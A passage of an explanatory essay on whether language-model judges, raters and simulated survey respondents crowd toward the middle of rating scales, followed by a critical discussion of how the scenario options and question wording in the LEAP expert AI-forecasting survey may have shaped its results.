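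A more flexible rule is to favor whichever option is between the others. This rule would predict the hiring result, and following it need not be a mistake. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* argues that when people can only estimate values imprecisely, comparing how the options rank on each attribute can improve their choices on average, and that this comparison produces a compromise effect. A model with imprecise estimates might learn to make the same comparison. An experimenter could distinguish this rule from a preference for balance by using Chernev's design and putting the most balanced option at one end of the range.

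Leftover order effects are the least interesting explanation, but they are possible. GPT-4's order bias may have been weaker or different with three candidates than with two, as in the example with L, M and H, and this could have revealed a slight preference that the order had hidden. The hiring study can be used to test this because the researchers tried every combination of qualifications for the third candidate. In the mirror-image case, the third candidate has 8 years of the first qualification and 1 of the second, which puts the candidate with 6 and 3 in the middle. If GPT-4's preference moved to that candidate, a hidden preference for one of the original two could not explain both results.

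## Do language models retreat to the middle of rating scales?

A grader may give most essays 3 out of 5 because of central tendency bias, because the essays are average, or because the grader is unsure about them and hedges honestly.

Suppose two graders each mark the same 200 essays from 1 to 5.

| Score deserved | Essays | Grader who avoids the ends | Grader who is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | All get 2 | All get 2 |
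| 3 | 100 | All get 3 | Half get 2, half get 4 |
| 5 | 50 | All get 4 | All get 4 |

The first grader can tell the essays apart perfectly but never gives a 1 or a 5. The second can't tell the strong essays from the better-looking half of the average ones, so it gives both groups a 4. It also can't tell the weak essays from the other half of the average ones, so it gives both of those groups a 2. Both graders' scores average 2, 3 and 4 for essays that deserve 1, 3 and 5, so a graph of average given scores against deserved scores looks the same for both.

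A researcher can tell the first two graders apart by checking what the essays they scored 4 deserved. All of the first grader's deserve a 5, so the score is too low. Half of the second grader's deserve a 5 and half a 3, so a 4 is right on average, and stretching the scores toward the ends would make them less accurate. The third possibility, that most of the essays deserve a middle score, is easier to rule out. Even a perfect grader would give mostly 3s if 180 of the 200 essays deserved a 3, but a researcher can prevent this by choosing equal numbers of essays at each level.

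### Scoring drawings of clocks

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, used such a balanced sample to test models on a medical task. In the clock drawing test, which screens for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing 11:10 and a scorer rates it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave four language models, at temperature 0, a short description of each score and 597 drawings from a national study of older Americans, about 100 at each score. For comparison, they trained image-recognition models on other drawings from the same study. The table shows the best image-recognition model alongside the language models.

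| Model | Average error (points) | Within one point | Impaired drawings flagged | Intact drawings cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained image model | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

GPT-5 came within one point as often as the trained model, but more of its errors went toward the middle. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inward, so any imperfect grader will show some of this pattern. The trained model, which serves as a baseline, erred toward the middle on 25.6 percent of the drawings, compared with 34.0 percent for GPT-5, a significant but moderate difference.

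GPT-5 behaved differently at the two ends of the scale. It gave a 0 to 34 drawings that deserved a 0 and to only 2 that deserved a 1. It could therefore tell at least some of these drawings apart but underused the lowest score, like the first grader in the example. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 percent of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 percent of those that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues argue that because GPT-5 gives some 5s, it must be able to recognize a top drawing but avoids giving the top score. But GPT-5 gave 5s slightly more often to the drawings that deserved a 4, so it was not separating the two groups as the human scorers did, which looks more like the unsure grader.

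The researchers tested two other explanations by changing GPT-5's prompt. The model might not know what each score looks like, so they added 30 scored examples, five per level. Medical language might also make it cautious, so they removed the clinical terms and told it to act as an expert in image quality.

| Prompt | Average error (points) | Deserved 0, scored 0 | Deserved 5, scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
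| Standard | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without clinical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

Examples more than doubled accuracy at the top of the scale but barely helped at the bottom. This would fit GPT-5 having misjudged the line between a 4 and a 5 but having a bias against giving a 0. Removing the clinical terms made the scores worse, so medical caution is an unlikely cause. Gemini and Claude also still erred toward the middle when given examples, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern on drawings from a Thai clinic. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences passes on people's dislike of extreme ratings, but they did not test this.

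These errors are less worrying for screening than they seem. In the audit, a score of 3 or below counts as a sign of impairment, so a drawing that deserves a 0 but gets a 1 is still flagged, and one that deserves a 5 but gets a 4 still passes. Zhang and colleagues warn that overrating the worst drawings could lead to missed cases, but their cutoff is above the middle of the scale, so a pull toward the middle should mainly cause false alarms. The results for the other three models fit this prediction. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 1 percent of the impaired drawings but flagged 72 percent of the intact ones. Harsh grading could also cause false alarms, but it can't explain why these models overrated the worst drawings.

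### Judges that crowd the top or bottom

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), LLM judges mostly favored the upper end of the scale, although Zhang and colleagues cite the study among their evidence that such judges usually compress their scores toward the center. Five models scored written responses from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of them, GPT-4o leaned toward 4, and Mistral Small gave more 4s than human graders did. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports similarly generous scores from models rating how relevant passages are to a search.

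Li and colleagues then changed parts of the prompt that should not affect the score. They reversed or shuffled the list describing what each score means, and replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. They also added a sample answer labeled as worth 5, which, unlike the other changes, gives the judge real information. The table shows how many scores changed for three of the judges on one set of 2,780 responses.

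| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores described from 5 down to 1 | 24% | 24% | 46% |
| Scores described in random order | 23% | 31% | 35% |
| Letter grades | 18% | 20% | 31% |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| Model answer worth 5 added | 46% | 39% | 36% |

Most of these changes were small. When reversing the list changed GPT-4o's score, the score moved by an average of 1.2 points. Li and colleagues didn't subtract the changes that occur when a judge gets the same prompt twice, so the true effects may be smaller.

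Changing the order or labels of the scores barely affected their overall distribution, except in Qwen3-8B. A judge that favors 4s still favors them when the description of a 4 moves from fourth place to second, or when the 4 is relabeled B. The position view can therefore explain some changes in individual scores but not why scores crowd together, which seems to depend on what the scores mean.

Typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, also leave much of a scale unused. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 36 datasets with graded scales. It measured the "effective" number of levels in a set of answers, which is 5 if the answers are spread evenly over five levels and 2 if over two. The models used 60 to 76 percent as many effective levels as the correct answers did. On four datasets with unordered categories, such as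 topics, the figure was 87 to 102 percent.

The models did not generally choose the middle of the scale. Jev's most common answer was in the lower part of the scale on 21 datasets, in the middle on 9 and in the upper part on 6. On a 14-level toxicity scale with about equal numbers of texts at each level, Jev gave the lowest rating 66 percent of the time.

Dividing the scale more finely made the problem worse. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of levels from 2 to 14 for the same texts, Jev's shortfall in effective levels rose from 4 to 46 percent. With 14 levels, Kev-4B and Kev-9B also had shortfalls, of 32 and 25 percent, even though their average probabilities covered almost the whole scale. Their first choice was typically only about five percentage points ahead of their second. Always taking the most probable answer, as happens at temperature 0, exaggerates such a slight lean.

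The same crowding can look like a preference for the middle, depending on which levels the researcher offers. Gao and colleagues had Jev rate the politeness of messages using three levels from a longer scale, and made each level correct equally often. Jev chose the middle level 22 percent of the time when the levels were close together and 68 percent of the time when they were spread across the scale, even though its accuracy was higher with the wider spacing. A test with only one set of levels could therefore show a strong central tendency or none in the same model.

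### Scores from an earlier evaluation

In many automated systems, a judge scores a draft, another model revises it and a judge scores it again, sometimes with the first score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether that old score affects the new one. They used 20 answers of decent but not exceptional quality, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

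- The judge saw only the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
- The prompt also said that the answer was a revision.
- The prompt called the answer a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was really a random number below 4.

The answers themselves never changed. The next table compares the third condition with the first. Results are averaged over four temperatures, with 100 calls for each combination of judge, answer, condition and temperature.

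| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, whose rise in pass rate could also be due to chance. The drop was weakest for code reviews.

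It is less clear that this is anchoring. Every earlier score was a fail, so the judges may have marked the answer down because someone had apparently rejected it, whatever the number. If the judges were anchoring on the number, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower their scores more than one of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 on two answers. GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing an average of 5.0 with no added information, 4.8 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.4 when the prompt also included an earlier score. It made hardly any difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27, as expected with anchoring.

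The judges also had no reason to think the earlier scores were random. A human examiner who learned that a colleague had failed an essay might reasonably look harder for faults, so part of the drop fits the information view. The system's designers may still not want earlier scores to influence the judges, since a second opinion is less useful if it depends on the first.

The lower scores were often closer to the middle of the scale, but only because the earlier scores were low. The researchers didn't show the judges any passing scores, so we can't tell from this experiment whether an earlier 5 would raise scores toward the top of the scale. When Li and colleagues included a sample answer labeled with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give scores close to that number, which suggests that anchors can shift scores in different directions.

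Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score did not reduce the drop for the summary, which was 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. With the warning, however, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered. Asking the model to assess each criterion step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The warning worked better on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted a company's marketing messages into three compliance categories. The researchers supplied a wrong earlier label for 219 messages that an older model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 76 percent to 68 percent without the warning and to 74 percent with it. The older model had mislabeled another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 22 percent of these when the label was hidden and 11 percent when it was shown.

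### Ties as a middle verdict

A judge comparing two responses may be able to pick the first, pick the second, or call a tie. Most of the evidence suggests that language models don't call ties often, which counts against a bias toward the middle.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports how often people call a tie on Chatbot Arena, a website where they vote on responses from two anonymous models. People called a tie in 11.4 percent of votes for a typical pair of models and 21.1 percent when the models were closely matched. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25 percent of single-question comparisons and had trouble recognizing the ties that people saw. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 called a tie in 3.9 percent of 7,000 comparisons. These studies used different responses, so the gap between people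 and models is only approximate.

Some judges often choose ties. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a tie was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict on several questions where GPT-4o-mini usually picked a winner. GPT-4o-mini's picks were not very consistent, since its verdict on one of those questions changed in 46 percent of repetitions.

Instructions can also change how often judges call ties. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) paired answers with the same content but added citations or source labels to one answer in each pair. The correct verdict was a tie, yet GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 86 percent of the time on one set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so about half the time.

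Telling the judges to ignore citations reduced this preference but led to unwarranted ties. In another 100 pairs, both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step in the supporting evidence. Two human annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 of them. Under stricter instructions, the judges began to call many of these pairs ties, even though they still chose correctly at least 93 percent of the time when one answer was wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish ties that hide a real difference, which are a retreat to the middle, from ties between equal answers and ties on close calls where people are also unsure.

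No published study seems to have shown a judge the same pairs of responses with and without a tie option, which would be the direct test. If the judge, once it had to choose, picked the better response in only about half of the pairs it had called ties, it probably had no preference in those pairs. Picking the better response in most of them would mean it had a preference that it didn't report when it could call a tie.

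In one experiment, GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers, so many pairs of responses received equal scores. In 3,662 of these pairs, one response had a better reference score. When GPT-5 compared the two responses directly, it picked a winner in 98 percent of these pairs and was right 78.5 percent of the time, so it could often detect differences that its separate scores didn't show.

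Judges still face close calls when they have no tie option. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) offers a "no preference" verdict because forcing a choice between equally good answers adds noise. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* counts a pair as a tie when the judge's verdict flips after the two passages switch places, which happened in roughly 24 to 45 percent of pairs, and more often when the passages were close in relevance. These ties reflect position bias on hard comparisons, so they aren't comparable to GPT-5's 4 percent tie rate, which counts explicit tie verdicts. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, order hardly affected the text-writing judges from 2026 but did affect the typed decision models, so counting flipped verdicts may find fewer ties with such text-writing judges.

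At least one model does choose a different kind of middle verdict too often. Gao and colleagues gave Jev 6,400 pairs of texts and asked whether the first text implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. "Neither" was correct for a third of the pairs, but Jev chose it for 39 percent, and wrongly choosing it accounted for 51 percent of Jev's errors. The researchers varied where "neither" appeared in the list of options, so its position can't explain why Jev overused it.

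### Models answering questionnaires

Researchers also use language models to stand in for survey respondents. Adding a neutral midpoint to a question can change how people answer, and *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja et al., 2023) tested whether this and other changes to questions affect models in the same way. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports that Tjuatja and colleagues found that models did not show human-like response biases and reacted to changes in wording that don't affect people.

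*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that every model tested strongly favored whichever answer was labeled A. Averaging over all possible answer orders corrected for this but moved the models' answers toward an equal split among the options. On a five-point scale, an equal split averages 3, so a model that answers at random can appear to hold moderate opinions.

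Recent models choose the midpoint much more often than people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 47 generative language models eleven facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, including their age, education and position. The models then answered 68 questions about work as if they were those employees.

| Respondents | Answers at the midpoint | Answers at either end |
|---|---|---|
| 263 employees | 21% | 27% |
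| Median of 47 models | 38% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 0% |

The 11 newest models varied their answers even less than the 36 older ones, but the researchers made so many comparisons that this difference could be due to chance. They suggest that training models to give moderate answers as assistants might explain it, but did not test this.

Some of this crowding may reflect real uncertainty, because the eleven facts are little help in predicting how someone will answer. A statistical model that used them to predict each person's answers did only 1 percent better than one that ignored them. If a language model rates an employee as equally likely to answer 1 or 5, its average estimate is 3, even though it rates 3 itself as unlikely.

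In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's tests of 14 typed decision models, the models' probabilities, averaged over the employees, were fairly close to the real distribution of answers. When the researchers instead rounded each model's average estimate to a single answer, the gap between the distributions rose from between 0.04 and 0.16 to between 0.22 and 0.41, on a measure where 0 means they are identical. Much of the variety missing from these models' rounded answers was therefore present in their probabilities. Asking a text-writing model the same question many times doesn't solve the problem, because its answers about the same person hardly vary.

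Giving a model more information about the person also seems to help. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated respondents said how much financial risk they would take. Their answers clustered in the middle more when they were based only on demographics than when they were also based on survey answers. The answer format also mattered. When the models had to choose a multiple of 10 from 0 to 100, their answers to numerical questions clustered around a few values. The answers were spread more smoothly when the models could choose any number, but the average was too low in both formats. None of these studies asked models for the probability of an AI catastrophe under different answer formats.

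Even a genuine preference for the midpoint is hard to interpret. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research showing that people choose a middle category because they hold a moderate view, are undecided or don't want to reveal their opinion. The researchers therefore let models decline to answer political questions and did not count vague answers as neutral.

A model's answers about itself may not match its behavior either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 25 models rated their own habits, such as how cautious or wordy they are, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. When Contreras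 replaced direct statements with short scenarios about the same habits, the models' rankings on the two versions were essentially unrelated.

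## Do expert forecasts of AI progress depend on the scenarios offered?

Contreras could check the models' descriptions of themselves against samples of their writing, but nobody can check a forecast about 2030 that quickly. If a survey's options influence experts' forecasts, the problem may go unnoticed for years. This worry led to a dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025. LEAP surveys 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy monthly. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

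The first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes each in several paragraphs. The main differences are as follows.

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
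| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work done in days to months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Cars | None can drive everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a person can drive | They also go off-road and are far safer |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home and fix the plumbing |

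An ability counted only if AI could do the task about as reliably as a professional and for no more than that person's salary. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The institute plans to ask panelists for their choice in December 2030 and score the predictions.

On average, experts assigned 28 percent to the slow scenario and 23 percent to the rapid one, which leaves 49 percent for the moderate one. Superforecasters assigned 14 percent to the rapid scenario and the public assigned 26 percent. Both groups also gave the moderate scenario the largest share.

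### An objection to the slowest option

Four days after the report came out, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that even the slow scenario required a great deal of progress. Bouchard thought it described something at or close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Respondents could not answer "none of these", and seeing so much progress labeled "slow" might raise their expectations. This could be anchoring or, on the information view, a reasonable inference that knowledgeable researchers consider this much progress the minimum. Bouchard would have made the lowest option a scenario in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly before 2031.

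Household robots were Bouchard's main example. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, predicted that a reliable general household robot would arrive in mid-2032. A Morgan Stanley analyst with a reputation for optimism expected robots that do household chores to take about another decade. These comparisons are imperfect because the robot in the slow scenario is slower than a person, works only in some homes and sometimes needs help.

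Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied in the comments on Bouchard's post, as did Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute. Both pointed to the words "best matching". If AI stagnated, the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three, so a respondent who expected stagnation could say so by giving it a high percentage. They also noted that other LEAP questions allow very low answers. Murphy added that every extra scenario makes a survey more tiring and can make the answers worse. The team had tried a version with a section on current AI abilities. Murphy reported that some respondents, contrary to Bouchard, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

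The "best matching" reply shows that a skeptic could answer truthfully, but the options could still have influenced the answer. In the television study by Schwarz and colleagues, everyone could answer truthfully on either scale, yet the scale changed what they reported.

Tereick also argued that if respondents had thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the minimum, they would have given it more than 28 percent. Bouchard replied that this reasoning could excuse any result. If slow had received 95 percent, a defender could have said that respondents had seen past the wording. Tereick's argument is somewhat stronger than Bouchard suggests, since a very high figure for slow would have shown that the options didn't stop people from expressing skepticism. But Bouchard is right that you can't tell from one version of a question how much its wording matters. Tereick agreed that an option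 for less progress than in any of the three scenarios might have improved the question.

The other LEAP questions provide some support for the institute. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the best AI score was 19 percent when the survey began, and the median expert expected 75 percent by 2030. Respondents wrote in their own forecasts rather than choosing from scenarios, so the scenarios can't be the only reason they expected considerable progress. But no formula matches a FrontierMath score to a slow, moderate or rapid scenario, so the scenarios could still have shifted the answers to the disputed question.

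The first version of the report's summary added to the confusion. In it, Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, "with few improvements in capabilities relative to today". This description was closer to the scenario Bouchard wanted than to the one respondents read, which included robots that could load a dishwasher. A reader of the summary could easily have concluded that experts gave stagnation a 28 percent chance.

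### The slow scenario in December 2026

In a comment on a later post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. With four years to go, AI has already met or passed much of what the scenario describes outside robotics. The strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the scenario's standard of completing half of all eight-hour programming jobs is probably within reach. People routinely use AI to draft emails and review literature. In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond the slow scenario, in which it rarely solves difficult problems.

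The physical abilities are less advanced. No car can yet drive everywhere a person can, which matches the slow scenario. Household robots are the hardest to judge because the survey's conditions on cost and reliability rule out an expensive demonstration that works only some of the time.

The slow scenario was less extreme than Bouchard believed, at least for work on a computer. It may still have influenced the answers in 2025, because an anchor that later turns out to be accurate can still affect an estimate. But the same question would measure something different now, because an expert who read these scenarios in December 2026 would see the slow one as close to a standstill in most areas, which is roughly the option Bouchard asked for.

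### A share of panelists is not a probability

The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally stated that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. But respondents had predicted a percentage of panelists, not the probability of rapid progress. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

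Bouchard raised this problem too, and a writer known as titotal explained it in detail in December 2025, distinguishing three things a survey could ask for:

- the probability that progress will be rapid
- the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice
- the percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid"

LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. A footnote in the report described the answers as probabilities of what the panel would choose, but the main text presented them as the probability of rapid progress.

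Suppose an expert believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks the panel is 90 percent likely to choose "rapid". If it isn't, the expert thinks the panel is still 20 percent likely to do so. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

The expert should answer 36 percent, even though they believe rapid progress is only 23 percent likely. If the panel has a 10 percent chance of being wrong in either direction, the answer is 28 percent. This expert's answer matches their belief only if they trust the panel completely or expect its errors to cancel out.

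The best answer for the percentage of panelists also depends on how the institute scores it. In LEAP, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so an expert does best by giving the average of the possible outcomes, which is about 35 percent in titotal's version of the example. If the penalty grew in proportion to the error, the best answer would be the median outcome, which in this example is 20 percent, the result if progress isn't rapid.

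We can also use the same arithmetic to work backward from an expert's answer to their belief. Suppose an expert expects 90 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20 percent to choose it otherwise. An answer of 23 percent would then imply that the expert sees only a 4 percent chance of rapid progress (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.20 ≈ 0.23). If the expert instead expects 10 percent of panelists to be wrong in either case, the same answer would imply a 16 percent chance. But we can't correct LEAP's average this way, because we don't know how reliable the respondents expected the panel to be or which question they thought they were answering.

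At least one forecaster, David Mathers, misread the question. He wrote that he had taken it to be about the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. The institute had already left out a different question, about AI in schools, because so many people had misinterpreted it.

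Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, defended asking about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. A direct question would then have no agreed answer to score against, whereas the institute can count the panel's choices. Karger also argued that even an expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens can usefully predict what other experts will say. In titotal's view, one question can't separate an expert's forecast of AI progress from their forecast of the panel's choices. An answer of 50 percent could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and expects the panel to recognize it if it happens, or from someone who has a firm view about AI but thinks the panelists will choose at random. To separate the two, titotal proposed asking for the expert's own probability first and then asking about the panel.

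By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. That is fair for the report as a whole, but only a few of its 18 questions are about AI progress in general, and this one was easy to quote out of context. In *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Gizmodo treated the figure as the experts' odds of rapid progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) later quoted the corrected wording.

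### Why a peak in the middle doesn't prove bias

The moderate scenario, described in the survey as a "middle-of-the-road future", received about half of the predicted choices. This could reflect a preference for the middle option, but unbiased experts could also have given the same answers.

The survey's designers may have written the middle scenario to match what they expected most experts to believe. Murphy explained that the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities. A clothing store may sell more mediums than smalls or larges because the manufacturer cut the medium to fit the most people. If a survey's designers know their field well, its middle scenario will be popular for the same reason.

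AI may also progress at different speeds in different areas. One LEAP respondent expected rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics. Another thought the moderate scenario was achievable even in 2025, but was less sure about the robots. Someone who expects rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics has to give one answer for both, and could sensibly choose the moderate scenario even though it describes neither area correctly.

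Asking for a percentage of panelists can also create a peak in the middle. Suppose an expert thinks the three scenarios are equally likely, and expects 70 percent of panelists to choose the right one and 30 percent to choose a neighboring one. The expert would then expect, on average, about 43 percent of panelists to choose the middle scenario, because it neighbors both of the others.

| State of AI in 2030 | Choose slow | Choose moderate | Choose rapid |
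|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Moderate | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Rapid | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| **Average, which the expert predicts** | **28%** | **43%** | **28%** |

This expert doesn't favor the moderate scenario but still assigns it 43 percent, because mistaken choices from the scenarios on either side add to its share. The result is fairly close to LEAP's actual averages of 28, 49 and 23 percent.

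Partition dependence can't explain why the moderate scenario's share peaks at 49 percent, because a pull toward an equal split would move that share toward 33 percent. A compromise effect might explain it. Respondents might favor the middle scenario themselves, or they might correctly predict that panelists will favor it in 2030. In the second case, the forecast would be accurate even though the panel was biased.

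### What a stagnation scenario would reveal

The institute could learn more by giving half of the experts a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves after 2025. If "best matching" works as Murphy and Tereick believe, the new scenario should take support only from the slow one, because any future closer to moderate or rapid than to slow is even further from stagnation. Moderate and rapid should therefore stay at 49 and 23 percent, and the 28 percent for slow would be divided between slow and stagnation.

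The three explanations of a middle answer predict different results.

| Explanation | Effect of adding stagnation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The set creates the preference | Slow gains on moderate, because it is no longer at the end of the range | The shift remains when respondents know that the range of scenarios is arbitrary |
| The set carries information | Slow and stagnation together get more than 28 percent, at the expense of moderate and rapid | The shift shrinks when respondents know that the range is arbitrary |
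| Respondents react to position | Support moves toward whichever scenarios are listed in the middle | The shift follows the list when the order changes |

If the four scenarios are listed from slowest to fastest, the slow scenario moves from the end to the inside of both the list and the range. A reaction to list position could then look the same as a compromise effect, so the experiment needs several orders as well as two sets of scenarios. Partition dependence would also raise the total for stagnation and slow, because two of the four options would now describe little progress. This increase could resemble the information effect, but it should remain when respondents know that the range is arbitrary.

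The size of the shift would show how much the forecast depends on the options, but not which version of the survey was better. Experts who had forgotten to consider stagnation might give more accurate forecasts after reading about it. The result in 2030 would help show which version was closer.

### A scale with a lower floor

Murphy's main example of a question with a wider range was the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, which ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would reach each level by 2040. The scale has ten levels, but the first survey offered only the top six:

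| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Important in its category | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The videocassette recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture |
| 10 | Changes the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

LEAP repeated the question in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, leaving 30 percent for levels 5 to 7. Experts therefore expected large effects even though they could choose a level that compared AI to a brand of windshield wipers. This supports Murphy's claim that a low option alone would not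 have produced low forecasts. But the question was about effects on society by 2040, so the answers don't show how experts would have responded to a stagnation scenario for 2030.

The answers also changed while the list of levels stayed the same. Among experts who answered both surveys, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most common top choice moved from level 7 to level 8. They were evidently responding to more than the layout of the list. But levels 7 and 8 are the two middle options of the six, so the change doesn't show whether superforecasters are drawn to the middle.

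Leaving out levels 1 to 4 could also affect the forecasts. The midpoint of levels 5 to 10 is 7.5, and the midpoint of levels 1 to 10 is 5.5. By the formula for partition dependence, a respondent who gave an equal split a weight of 0.1 would report an average level 0.2 lower if the survey offered all ten levels. That difference is as large as the rise among experts over nine months. However, many respondents thought AI had already passed levels 5 and 6, and people may give levels 1 to 4 a probability of zero.

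### The same scenarios in a survey of economists

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used very similar scenarios in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, then predicted economic growth, employment and inequality if it came about. The averages were as follows.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
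|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The average economist assigned 61.4 percent to moderate or rapid progress, compared with 72 percent for the average expert in LEAP's first survey. The superforecasters assigned slightly more to slow progress than to moderate progress, so the middle scenario doesn't always get the highest percentage.

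The moderate scenario was still popular when respondents gave probabilities instead of predicting percentages of panelists. The expert in the example, who thinks all three scenarios are equally likely, would give each a probability of one-third, which would remove the peak in the middle. Mistaken choices spilling over toward the middle therefore can't fully explain the moderate scenario's popularity. A real belief in moderate progress, a compromise effect or the averaging of fast and slow areas could explain the rest.

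LEAP included a shorter version of the economists' survey in February 2026, and the answers differed. The table shows the median economist's answers.

| Scenario | Economists' survey | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39.9% | 25.0% |
| Moderate | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Rapid | 10.0% | 20.0% |

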